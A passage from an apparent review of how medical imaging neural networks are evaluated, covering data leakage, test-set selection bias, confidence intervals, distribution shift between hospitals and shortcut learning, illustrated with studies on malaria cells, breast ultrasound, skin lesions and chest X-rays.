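Leakage doesn't always produce a large error. In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) tested a small CNN of the same name on 27,558 images of single blood cells from the US National Institutes of Health. The cells come from about 200 microscope slides, and half of them contain malaria parasites. The CNN scored 97.1% when the team split the data by cell and 95.6% when they kept the cells of each slide together. The 1.45-point difference is not much larger than the standard deviation of 1.02 points between runs with the slide-level split.

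All eight networks in the comparison scored lower with the slide-level split, but they shared the same data, so the eight results aren't independent. The large networks with ImageNet weights lost only 0.25 to 0.47 points. When the team trained three of them from random weights, the loss grew from 0.25 to 0.75 points for ResNet-18 and from 0.39 to 0.97 for MobileNetV2, but hardly changed for EfficientNet-B0.

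The labels may explain why the effect is so much smaller than in brain MRI. A blood slide from an infected patient also contains healthy cells, so recognizing the slide doesn't reveal whether a particular cell is infected. In the Alzheimer's datasets, all slices from one person have the same label, so recognizing the person is enough to predict it.

Having the same patients in the training and test sets can also inflate test scores. *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype* reports that 67 of the 478 patients (14%) in the data for a modified ResNet-50 for lung tissue slides had contributed image patches to both sets. The network's AUC fell from 92% to 89% after it was retrained on data regrouped by patient.

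Even a small leak can change which model looks best. With the cell-level split, MalariaNet seemed to match MobileNetV2 (97.1% against 96.9%) with about a hundredth of its parameters. With the slide-level split, it scored 0.9 points lower than MobileNetV2. Hou and colleagues also tried a different output layer, which seemed to add 7.0 points on images from another laboratory. When they retrained both versions with the slide-level split, the gain shrank to 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs.

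### Choosing the winner on the test set

A developer can also cause leakage by comparing several architectures on the test set and reporting the best score, because this uses the test set to choose the model. The chosen network is probably good, but part of its score comes from luck on those particular images.

Suppose 20 networks each have a true accuracy of 90%, and a developer tests them all on the same 100 images. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 95% on average. Real networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the effect smaller. Choosing the training epoch with the highest test accuracy inflates the score in the same way. Validation data are meant for these choices, but *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined all the classification papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a leading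 venue for medical image analysis, and found that only 65% used a separate test set.

A developer who sets the operating threshold just below the lowest score of any diseased test case gets a sensitivity of 100% on that test set, however poor the network is. In several of the dental studies that Hashim and colleagues reviewed, the researchers didn't say whether they had chosen the threshold before or after looking at the test results.

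Test scores also depend on the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training images. Two runs that differ only in their seed therefore produce different networks. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will score about 1.2 points above the average, so reporting only the best run could produce a typical improvement by chance. Developers can avoid this by reporting the mean and spread of all runs, as Hou and colleagues did. Their seeds also changed which slides went into the test set, so their spread of 1.02 points includes variation from both training and test set selection.

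### How precise is a score on 100 images?

Even if a developer avoids all these mistakes and the network classifies 97 of 100 independent test images correctly, another 100 patients from the same hospital would probably give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true accuracy for about 95% of possible test sets.

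The simplest formula gives 97% ± 3.3 points, which extends beyond 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a proportion p measured on n images, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.97 and n = 100, it runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. The true error rate could therefore be 1% or more than 8%. With the same accuracy on 500 images, the interval runs from 95.1% to 98.2%, and on 5,000 images from 96.5% to 97.4%.

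Suppose one network gets 95 of the 100 images right and a rival gets 98. Their intervals, 88.8% to 97.8% and 93.0% to 99.4%, overlap widely. Since both networks classified the same images, a more sensitive test uses only the images on which they disagree. In the best case for the rival, they disagree on three images and the rival is right on all three. If the networks were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same network a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. So these 100 images can't show which network is better.

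Unequal classes make the problem worse. When a disease is rare, accuracy is not very informative, and sensitivity depends on very few cases. Suppose a test set of 1,000 skin lesions contains 18 melanomas and a classifier detects 15 of them. Its sensitivity is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 94% because sensitivity is calculated from only the 18 melanomas.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such intervals contain the true value. The study simulated thousands of test sets based on the outputs of real models for medical imaging tasks, including 19 models on 12 classification tasks. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task, the measure and the method. Measures that average over classes, such as balanced accuracy, needed more cases than measures that pool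 all images, which makes sense when some classes are rare.

### Many images from few patients

The Wilson formula assumes that the images are independent. Slices from the same patient are not independent, because if the network gets one slice wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. The 20th slice from one patient therefore adds much less information than the first slice from a new patient.

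The design effect measures the loss. If each patient contributes m images, and the results for two images of the same patient have correlation ρ, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent images. For 1,000 slices from 50 patients, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 10.5, so the slices estimate the score about as precisely as 95 independent images would. At an accuracy of 97%, the Wilson formula would give an interval of 95.7% to 97.9% for the 1,000 slices, but the true uncertainty is closer to that of the 100-image example.

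Hou and colleagues measured how much grouping by slide adds to the uncertainty in accuracy on the malaria set, where each test set had between 3,320 and 4,719 cells but only 30 groups of slides. The Wilson interval, which treats cells as independent, was about ±0.6 points. They then used a bootstrap, resampling the slides in each test set with replacement 20,000 times and recalculating the accuracy each time. This gave an interval of ±1.2 points for two of the test sets and ±3.3 for the third. The design effect ranged from 4 to 27, so in the worst case several thousand cells gave only as much information as fewer than 200 independent ones. Adding more cells from the same slides would hardly have narrowed the interval.

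### Claims of superiority

According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI medical devices for approval. Researchers rarely report them. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) checked 221 MICCAI 2023 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumors, and found confidence intervals in only one. They reconstructed the missing intervals for 77 papers from the published averages. The typical interval was three times as wide as the gap between the best method and the runner-up.

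The 2025 study by Christodoulou and colleagues also covers classification. More than 80% of the papers it reviewed claimed that their new method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers supported this with a statistical test. The median gain in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical new method classified about five more images correctly than the earlier one.

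For each paper, they then estimated the probability that the new method was not really better than its closest rival. This depends on how often the two models are right on the same images, which papers seldom report, so they used typical values from other data. Less typical values led to similar conclusions. The probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 30% in 58% of them. The published results therefore leave considerable doubt, though they don't show that 86% of the claims are false. A test set would need at least eight times the median number of images, or about 4,000, to support a lead of one point.

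## What changes between hospitals, and how much accuracy is lost?

Even a large test set with no leakage shows only how a network performs on more images like the ones in its training data. Another hospital has other scanners, patients and doctors. The general term for such differences is distribution shift. If X is an image and Y its label, the joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and a distribution shift exists whenever

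P(X, Y) in training ≠ P(X, Y) in use

This definition of distribution shift covers everything from a new scanner to a new grading manual, but it doesn't indicate what has changed or whether the change can be corrected. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) therefore splits the joint distribution into factors that can change separately.

### Five kinds of shift

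They added a third variable, Z, for the patient's real anatomy, of which the image is an imperfect measurement. The role of the label depends on where it comes from. To find out, one can ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, so in this case the disease affects the anatomy and the anatomy affects the image. A radiologist's reading could change, so there the image leads to the label. This gives two ways to write the joint distribution, where the bar means "given":

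- Label from a biopsy or other independent test: P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z)
- Label read from the image: P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | X)

Each kind of shift is a change in one factor.

| Shift | Factor that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | P(X \| Z), how anatomy appears in the image | Training images come from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner, but the clinic has a 1.5-tesla one |
| Prevalence | P(Y), how common the disease is | Melanoma is common at a skin cancer clinic and rare at a family doctor's |
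| Manifestation | P(Z \| Y), what the disease does to the body | A screening program finds smaller, earlier tumors than a clinic for women with symptoms |
| Population | P(Z), the anatomy of the patients | One hospital's patients are older, and their brains have shrunk more |
| Annotation | P(Y \| X), how people label a given image | Senior radiologists label one collection and trainees another |

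Changes in stain or image-processing software are called acquisition shift, and differences in disease severity are called manifestation shift. Some labels are hard to fit into these categories; for example, a diagnosis taken from a radiology report may reflect blood tests as well as the image.

Different kinds of shift need different remedies. When only prevalence shifts, diseased and healthy patients each still look like their counterparts in the training data. The scores within each group keep their distribution, so sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change. Predictive values and calibration do change, but a developer who knows the new prevalence can correct the probabilities. If the AUC of a two-class network falls by more than chance would explain, something other than prevalence must have changed.

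A pure population shift is harmless in principle, because the same image should still get the same label, but only if the model is flexible enough and the training data include patients like the new ones. For acquisition shift, developers can convert images to a common resolution and brightness scale, or try to train features that don't depend on the scanner. Annotation shift may require experts to relabel some of the images. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease differs.

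A similar mismatch arises when the training images are a biased selection from the right population. Doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels contains few of the plainly harmless moles that most people have.

### Simulated changes

Some researchers test robustness by adding noise or blur to their own test images. These synthetic corruptions are convenient because the labels and patients stay the same and the researcher controls how much the images change. Natural shifts, the differences between real collections, are much harder to control because the patients and labeling can change along with the images.

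In *Wavelet-Enhanced CNN for Breast Ultrasound Classification Under Speckle Noise*, Onjun, Sritarapipat and Kaennakham (2026) designed a small CNN to separate benign from malignant breast lesions despite speckle, the grainy interference typical of ultrasound. To simulate speckle, they multiplied each pixel value by 1 + n, where n is a random number with a standard deviation of up to 0.2. The CNN's accuracy fell from 93.9% without added noise to 92.2% with the strongest noise, while a VGG16's fell from 87% to below 70%.

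The team then tested the best version of their CNN, without retraining, on 252 images from another public collection. Accuracy fell to 54.0% and AUC to 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing. The network missed 59 of the 98 malignant lesions, and calling every lesion benign would have been more accurate (61%). The 93.9% was probably inflated, since the internal data had no patient identities and the team split them by image. But leakage between training and test images can't explain why the network couldn't rank the new lesions. Simulated noise can expose a weakness, as it did in VGG16, but a network that withstands it may still fail at another hospital.

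### The usual size of the loss

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested a diagnostic network on external images. Of the 86 algorithms in these studies, 70 (81%) did worse on the external test. Almost half (42) lost at least 5 points, including 21 that lost at least 10.

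Small test sets give noisy scores, and the external sets were usually smaller than the development sets. But noise alone would produce about as many large gains as large losses, and AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that only four of the algorithms (4.6%) gained 5 points or more. The losses are therefore real, although some may not come from distribution shift. Leakage or selection on the test set can inflate the internal score. An external test removes that inflation, so the score would fall even if the two hospitals were identical.

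Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss, so their review can't be used to predict the loss for a new network. The studies also varied too much in disease, type of image and performance measure for the reviewers to pool them into one estimate. The review covers only algorithms whose developers ran an external test and published the result, and these algorithms may not be typical.

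### Four collections of breast ultrasound images

Wang (2026), in *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, used one procedure for four public collections, whereas a review of published papers compares networks built and tested in many different ways. The collections are BUS-BRA (1,875 lesion images), BUSI (647), BrEaST (266) and BUS-UCLM (264). Two networks pretrained on ImageNet, the CNN EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer, classified the lesions as benign or malignant.

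For internal tests, Wang divided each collection into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test data, with all images that shared a patient identifier in the same subset. For external tests, the networks trained on one collection and classified all the lesions in another, which gave twelve pairs of training and test collections. Each network received either the whole image or a crop around the lesion. With five random seeds, this came to 320 runs.

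On average, AUC fell from 80.1% on internal tests to 71.9% on external ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 72.3% to 63.5%. The table also shows the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Wang measured ECE before and after temperature scaling, a correction that divides all logits by one fitted number.

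| Network and input | Internal AUC | External AUC | External ECE, before | External ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, whole image | 82.0% | 67.2% | 16.1% | 14.6% |
| CNN, cropped | 85.9% | 73.5% | 13.3% | 12.4% |
| Transformer, whole image | 71.9% | 66.6% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| Transformer, cropped | 80.8% | 80.5% | 18.7% | 15.6% |
| Average | 80.1% | 71.9% | 18.0% | 15.0% |

The average loss was about 8 points, but the CNN lost 12 to 15 points and the transformer with cropped images lost almost nothing. This doesn't show that the transformer is immune to distribution shift, because its internal average comes from only four collections, some with tiny test sets, and the 95% confidence interval is 64.6% to 97.0%. The transformer also received larger images than the CNN (384 × 384 pixels against 224 × 224), so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the resolution.

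Cropping raised the external AUC by about 6 points for the CNN and 14 for the transformer. A whole ultrasound image includes surrounding tissue, framing and text from the machine, all of which differ between collections and which a model can use as shortcuts. But the crops relied on lesion positions that people had marked. A clinic would have to mark each lesion by hand or use another program to find it, and that program could fail too.

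The crops included a margin of 12% around the lesion. When Wang varied the margin on four of the pairs, the CNN's AUC was 77.8% with no margin and 73.8% with a 20% margin, and the transformer's fell from 83.4% to 80.6%. None of the alternatives differed significantly from 12%, but with only four pairs, the lowest p-value the test can produce is 0.125, so no difference could have been significant. The result is therefore weak evidence for Wang's conclusion that the exact margin isn't important, and tighter crops may well be better.

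Results depended heavily on the training collection. A transformer trained on crops from BUS-BRA, the largest collection, reached 90.5% on BUSI. One trained on whole images from BUS-UCLM scored 51.3% on BUSI, close to guessing. BUS-UCLM has images from only 38 patients, some of whom have both benign and malignant labels. Excluding the pairs that involve BUS-UCLM raises the average external AUC to 76.1%.

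Temperature scaling reduced the external ECE by 3 points on average, leaving a gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy. Wang fitted the temperature on validation images from the training collection, so the fit used no information about the external collection. In a quarter of the external runs, the validation set was too small to fit a temperature, so Wang left the scores unchanged. The AUC stayed the same, as it does with any rescaling of the logits.

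The internal scores may still be somewhat too high. BUSI and BUS-BRA list a separate patient for every image, so repeat images of the same person may go unnoticed, and Wang did not search for duplicates.

### Skin lesions from Austria and Australia to Spain

The loss of accuracy can be larger when there are more classes. Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, trained six networks on the seven classes of skin lesion in HAM10000. They kept all images of the same lesion together and used the same input size and ImageNet pretraining for every network. They then tested the networks on 15,172 images from BCN20000, a collection from a Barcelona hospital that used a different type of dermatoscope (a magnifying device for examining skin).

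Balanced accuracy, here the average sensitivity across the classes, fell from 66.4–70.0% on the internal test to 40.1–47.6% on the external test, an average loss of 25 percentage points. The AUC fell less, from 93–95% to 80–84%. The networks therefore kept much of their ability to rank lesions but often chose the wrong class.

Pınar and colleagues attribute this mainly to decision thresholds that no longer suit the new mix of diagnoses. That can't be the whole explanation. A pure prevalence shift would leave balanced accuracy unchanged. Lesions with the same diagnosis must also look different in the two collections, or doctors must label them differently. (A small part of the change may come from the averaging itself, because the Barcelona images have labels for only six of the seven classes.)

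The ranking of the networks also changed. ConvNeXt-T had the highest internal score but came second in Barcelona, behind Swin-T, a transformer that had been fourth internally. The internal ranking was unreliable, however, because the scores differed by only 3.6 points and a statistical test found no significant difference among the six networks. The team therefore overstates the change by calling it a reversal. Still, the internal test gave developers no good reason to choose any one of the six over the others.

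Calibration held up better than accuracy. With a temperature fitted on HAM10000, the external ECE was between 2.9% and 5.8%, so the networks' average confidence fell roughly in line with their accuracy. Refitting the temperature on 961 labeled images from Barcelona clearly improved ECE for two networks and worsened it for two others.

### Breast masses at three sites

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested three networks trained on mammograms from Duke University. All three build on a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet. The first is an ordinary fine-tuned VGG16. The second, ProtoPNet, classifies an image by its similarity to typical examples. The third, IAIA-BL, does the same but also learns from outlines that a radiologist drew on 15 of the training images. The external images came from Emory University and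 from iCAD, which sells software for reading mammograms.

| Network | Malignancy, Duke | Malignancy, Emory | Margin type, Duke | Margin type, Emory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 88% | 80% | 95% | 68% |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 69% | 92% | 65% |
| IAIA-BL | 84% | 74% | 95% | 63% |

The figures are AUCs. For malignancy, the average loss at Emory was 12 points. With 78 test images from Duke and 103 images of 58 patients from Emory, the confidence intervals overlap for every network, so the size of this loss is very uncertain. (At iCAD, 447 of the 449 masses were malignant, which makes an AUC for malignancy meaningless.)

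The threshold transferred even less well than the ranking. The team chose a threshold for VGG16 that detected 81% of the malignant cases at Duke. At Emory, the same threshold detected 96% of them but also flagged 43 of the 76 benign cases, so specificity fell from 83% to 43%. At iCAD, it detected only 70% of the malignant cases.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Moffett and colleagues looked for the five kinds of shift described by Castro and colleagues and found signs of all of them. Most of the Duke test images came from GE machines, while all the Emory images came from Hologic machines and had passed through different software. Emory's patients were younger, and 26% of its cases were malignant, compared with 46% at Duke. The training set of 516 images was probably too small to include every form that benign and malignant masses can take. One radiologist labeled the margins at Duke,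 while several did at Emory. Because all these changes happened together, the 12 points can't be divided among them.

The networks lost 12 points on malignancy but 29 on the type of margin, although the images, patients and scanners were the same for both tasks. A biopsy determines malignancy, whereas a radiologist judges the margin type, and experts often disagree about it. Differences in labeling therefore probably account for part of the larger loss. The Duke radiologist might have agreed with some of the predictions counted as errors at Emory.

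Labels may matter even more for chest X-rays. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) compared networks across several datasets and attributed poor generalization to a shift in the labels rather than in the images. Datasets do differ in how their labels are produced. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same software extracted the labels of two large American collections from radiology reports. The labels of PadChest, a Spanish collection, come from translated reports, and people checked 27% of them. That study tested only X-rays taken from back to front, which rules out differences in viewing angle but not in patients or labels.

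Comparisons between scanners come closer to isolating acquisition shift. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centers. Networks trained on images from one manufacturer or protocol lost an average of 5 points of AUC when tested on images from another. But hospitals with different scanners may also have different patients. Measuring acquisition shift alone would require scanning the same patients on both machines, and measuring annotation shift alone would require the same experts to label both collections.

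Moffett's study also shows that a network can base its decision on the lesion and still fail at a new hospital, which weakens the popular explanation that networks fail because they rely on the background. At least 92% of IAIA-BL's strongest responses fell inside the marked lesion area at every site, yet the network lost 10 points on malignancy, about as much as VGG16. The marked areas at Emory were larger, which makes this measure somewhat generous.

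### When performance holds

Large losses are common but not inevitable. Performance rose or fell by less than 5 points for 46.5% of the algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a meta-analysis, gives a pooled AUC of 93% for internal tests and 90% for external ones. Sensitivity differed more, at 89% internally and 83% externally.

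For age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* shows no loss. Networks averaged 91% sensitivity and 94% specificity in nine studies with external validation, compared with 90% and 91% in five studies without it. But both meta-analyses compare different networks in different studies, and teams with better networks may be more willing to test them elsewhere, so the averages can't show how much accuracy any one network would lose.

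A network can also score well on external data because the test is easy. Yu and colleagues warn that networks may do better on external data because of leakage or because the data are unrepresentative. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports one such case, in which the external set was a public collection of very straightforward breast ultrasound images. A network that does well on clear examples may still struggle with the ambiguous lesions for which a doctor would most want a second opinion.

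## Does the network detect the disease or something that accompanies it?

A network can also score well by recognizing something that accompanies the disease, such as a text tag, a treatment device or a scanner's noise. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It is correlated with the label in the training data but isn't part of the disease, so at another hospital it may be correlated with a different label or with none.

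### How training produces a shortcut

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. On an X-ray, it may appear only as a faint line at the lung's edge. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on the image. Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax images in a training set show a drain, and hardly any of the other images do.

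Filters that respond to the tube lower the loss faster than filters for the faint line, because the tube is bright and looks much the same in every patient. Soon the network gives the images with drains a probability of, say, 98%. In each training step, the push on an image's logit is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. For these images the gap is now 0.02, compared with 0.5 when the network predicted 50%, so they have almost no further effect. Only the 20% without a drain still train the network to detect the faint line.

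An internal test can't reveal that the network relies on chest drains, because about 80% of the test's pneumothorax images also show them. But the network will miss many cases in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that a single shortcut is more likely to dominate training when medical data are scarce.

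*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The team then labeled the test images for drains and found an AUC of 94% for cases with a drain and 77% for cases without one. Cases without a drain are the untreated, life-threatening ones, so the network performed worse where a mistake would do the most harm.

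Newer models show the same pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. Five did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, and the sixth detected pneumothorax no better than chance.

A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut, because one group may be harder to diagnose. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture network that detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, a gap that could exist without any shortcut. Experiments that change only the suspected shortcut provide stronger evidence.

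### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 93.1% on test images from those two sources combined and 81.5% on images from Indiana.

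Much of that internal score came from telling the two hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 86.1%. When the team tested the network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH. The network therefore ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital, so the 12-point drop mostly reflects an inflated internal score.

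To use this shortcut, a network has to recognize the hospital. Another CNN did so for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place metal tokens in the picture to mark left and right, and these differ between hospitals, but the CNN could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A CNN could also separate Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used different scanners, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital can learn a shortcut.

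To find out whether the pneumonia network used such information, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
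| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on internal tests, but its performance on the Indiana data did not improve. It is less certain whether the shortcut made the network worse there. The Indiana collection has only 39 pneumonia cases, so each AUC measured on it could be off by about 9 points in either direction.

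### COVID-19 and the markers on an X-ray

Many early COVID-19 classifiers learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so every difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, with the NIH collection as negatives. The network did well on the internal test but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain.

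Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in labeling don't explain it. A network trained instead on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, also performed well on internal data and poorly on external data.

The team then took a positive and a negative X-ray and swapped their left/right markers. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold in the negative image and fell by a factor of almost 300 in the positive one. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the negative image's odds by more than the marker did. Because this test used a single pair of images, it shows that a marker can decide the prediction but not how often it does.

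An external test can also miss shortcuts. Patients' shoulders tended to be higher in the positive images of both collections, and moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image raised the predicted odds that it was positive. Part of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may therefore come from posture. Zech and colleagues had made a similar point about chest drains, which hospitals everywhere use to treat a pneumothorax.

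### Ink on the skin

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the ink affects a CNN approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink.

The CNN's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly classified as harmless, was 84.1% without ink and 45.8% with ink. False alarms rose from 17 to 58 among the 107 moles. Because the lesions were identical, only the ink and small differences between photographs can explain the change. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, so the CNN would have looked excellent on a set of inked lesions with few harmless ones. Cropping the marked images to the lesion raised specificity to 97.2%.

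### Planted shortcuts and the choice of pretraining

In clinical images, researchers rarely know how strongly a shortcut is correlated with the disease. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) controlled this correlation by adding shortcuts to the images. They tested whether networks pretrained on ImageNet learn shortcuts more readily than networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and two other CNNs from both sets of weights and found similar trends in all four.

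The team planted four shortcuts:

- a small text tag near the upper left corner
- denoising, a filter that slightly smooths the image
- Poisson noise, the random grain of low-dose scans, at a level too faint to see
- the patient's gender, by selecting more women for the diseased group

For the first three, the task was to detect lung masses on X-rays or CT slices. For gender, it was to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on X-rays. The shortcut appeared in 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased training images. The team tested each network on two sets, one with the same pattern as the training data and one with the pattern reversed, so that the shortcut appeared in every healthy image.

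As the shortcut became more common, AUCs rose on the matching test, where the two kinds of pretraining gave similar results, and fell on the reversed test. With the tag on CT slices, the AUC on the reversed test dropped from 84% to 2% for ImageNet weights and to 22% for RadImageNet weights. An AUC of 2% means the ranking is almost completely reversed. With denoising, the AUC dropped from 70% to 1% for ImageNet and from 83% to 60% for RadImageNet. RadImageNet's advantage was smaller for gender but still statistically significant.

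RadImageNet weights therefore gave some protection, but a network with an AUC of 22% is still much worse than guessing. They gave no protection against noise in X-rays, perhaps because RadImageNet contains CT, MRI and ultrasound images but no X-rays. Both kinds of network relied heavily on that noise. Networks with random starting weights classified every X-ray patient as healthy, which made them appear to resist shortcuts. On CT slices, they did about as badly as networks with ImageNet weights.

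The experiment's training sets were tiny, with 248 to 500 images for training and validation together, and the X-ray test for lung masses had only 83 images. A tag that appears on every diseased image and no healthy one is also the worst case, because nothing in the training data shows that the tag is irrelevant. Real tags vary more than the planted ones. The AUCs near zero therefore show what can happen rather than what a typical hospital should expect. Still, earlier comparisons that favored ImageNet weights used internal tests, which this experiment shows can't detect the difference.

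Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024), much of the same team, looked for a cause in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*. They found that a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet is more sensitive to fine detail, which is mostly what noise and denoising change, than one pretrained on RadImageNet. When they removed fine detail from the ImageNet photographs before pretraining, the network became about as resistant to these shortcuts as the RadImageNet one. When they emphasized fine detail in RadImageNet, its resistance disappeared. Because the team changed the pretraining images in both directions, this is better evidence than a correlation. They also had to merge ImageNet's 1,000 classes into three, which may account for part of the effect. Sensitivity to fine detail also can't easily explain the use of gender as a shortcut.

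### Masking the disease, and the trouble with heat maps

Another test removes the part of the image that should matter. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 93,203 Spanish chest X-rays, some with the lungs blacked out and some with everything else blacked out. Networks trained and tested on images with a black box over the lungs and the area around them still reached an AUC of at least 74% for all five conditions. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 60% for pneumonia. Networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs.

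Some of this may reflect real signs of disease, because fluid around the lungs can extend past the mask and an enlarged heart stays visible when only the lungs are blacked out. The team therefore asked a radiology resident to read masked images, and he found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in the images without lungs. This suggests the networks used features that doctors don't, although one reader and 35 conditions are too few to be sure. Masked images also look unlike anything in the training data of a network trained on full images, so its low scores on "only lungs" images partly reflect the masking itself.

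The same test gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognize by the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained on the disc alone had an AUC of 78%, while those trained without it were close to chance. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in one class only, the AUC rose to 100%. The network was using the right region, but it was responding to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

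Heat maps color each part of an image by its estimated influence on the score. They can show where the influential pixels are, but not what the network has extracted from them. A bright spot on the lesion therefore does not prove that the network has learned the disease, although developers often present it as proof. Heat maps are also poorly suited to revealing a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a scanner's noise. Some maps barely depend on the network. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, so the maps probably showed edges in the image.

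Heat maps are still useful for suggesting what a network might be relying on. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find the markers and shoulders, then edited the images to test whether these affected the network's predictions.

### Age, sex and race

Networks can infer a patient's sex, age and self-reported race from medical images, even though radiologists mostly can't. If a disease is more common in one group of training patients, a network can use group membership as a shortcut for detecting it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 versions of DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from Boston. The largest gaps in how often the networks missed disease, up to 30 percentage points, were between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80.

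The team then froze each network's features and measured how well they predicted the patient's group. Networks whose features contained more information about age tended to have larger gaps in error rates between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 on the task of recognizing X-rays with no findings. This is consistent with a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because a disease may look different in old and young patients, and such differences can produce unequal error rates at a single threshold even without a shortcut.

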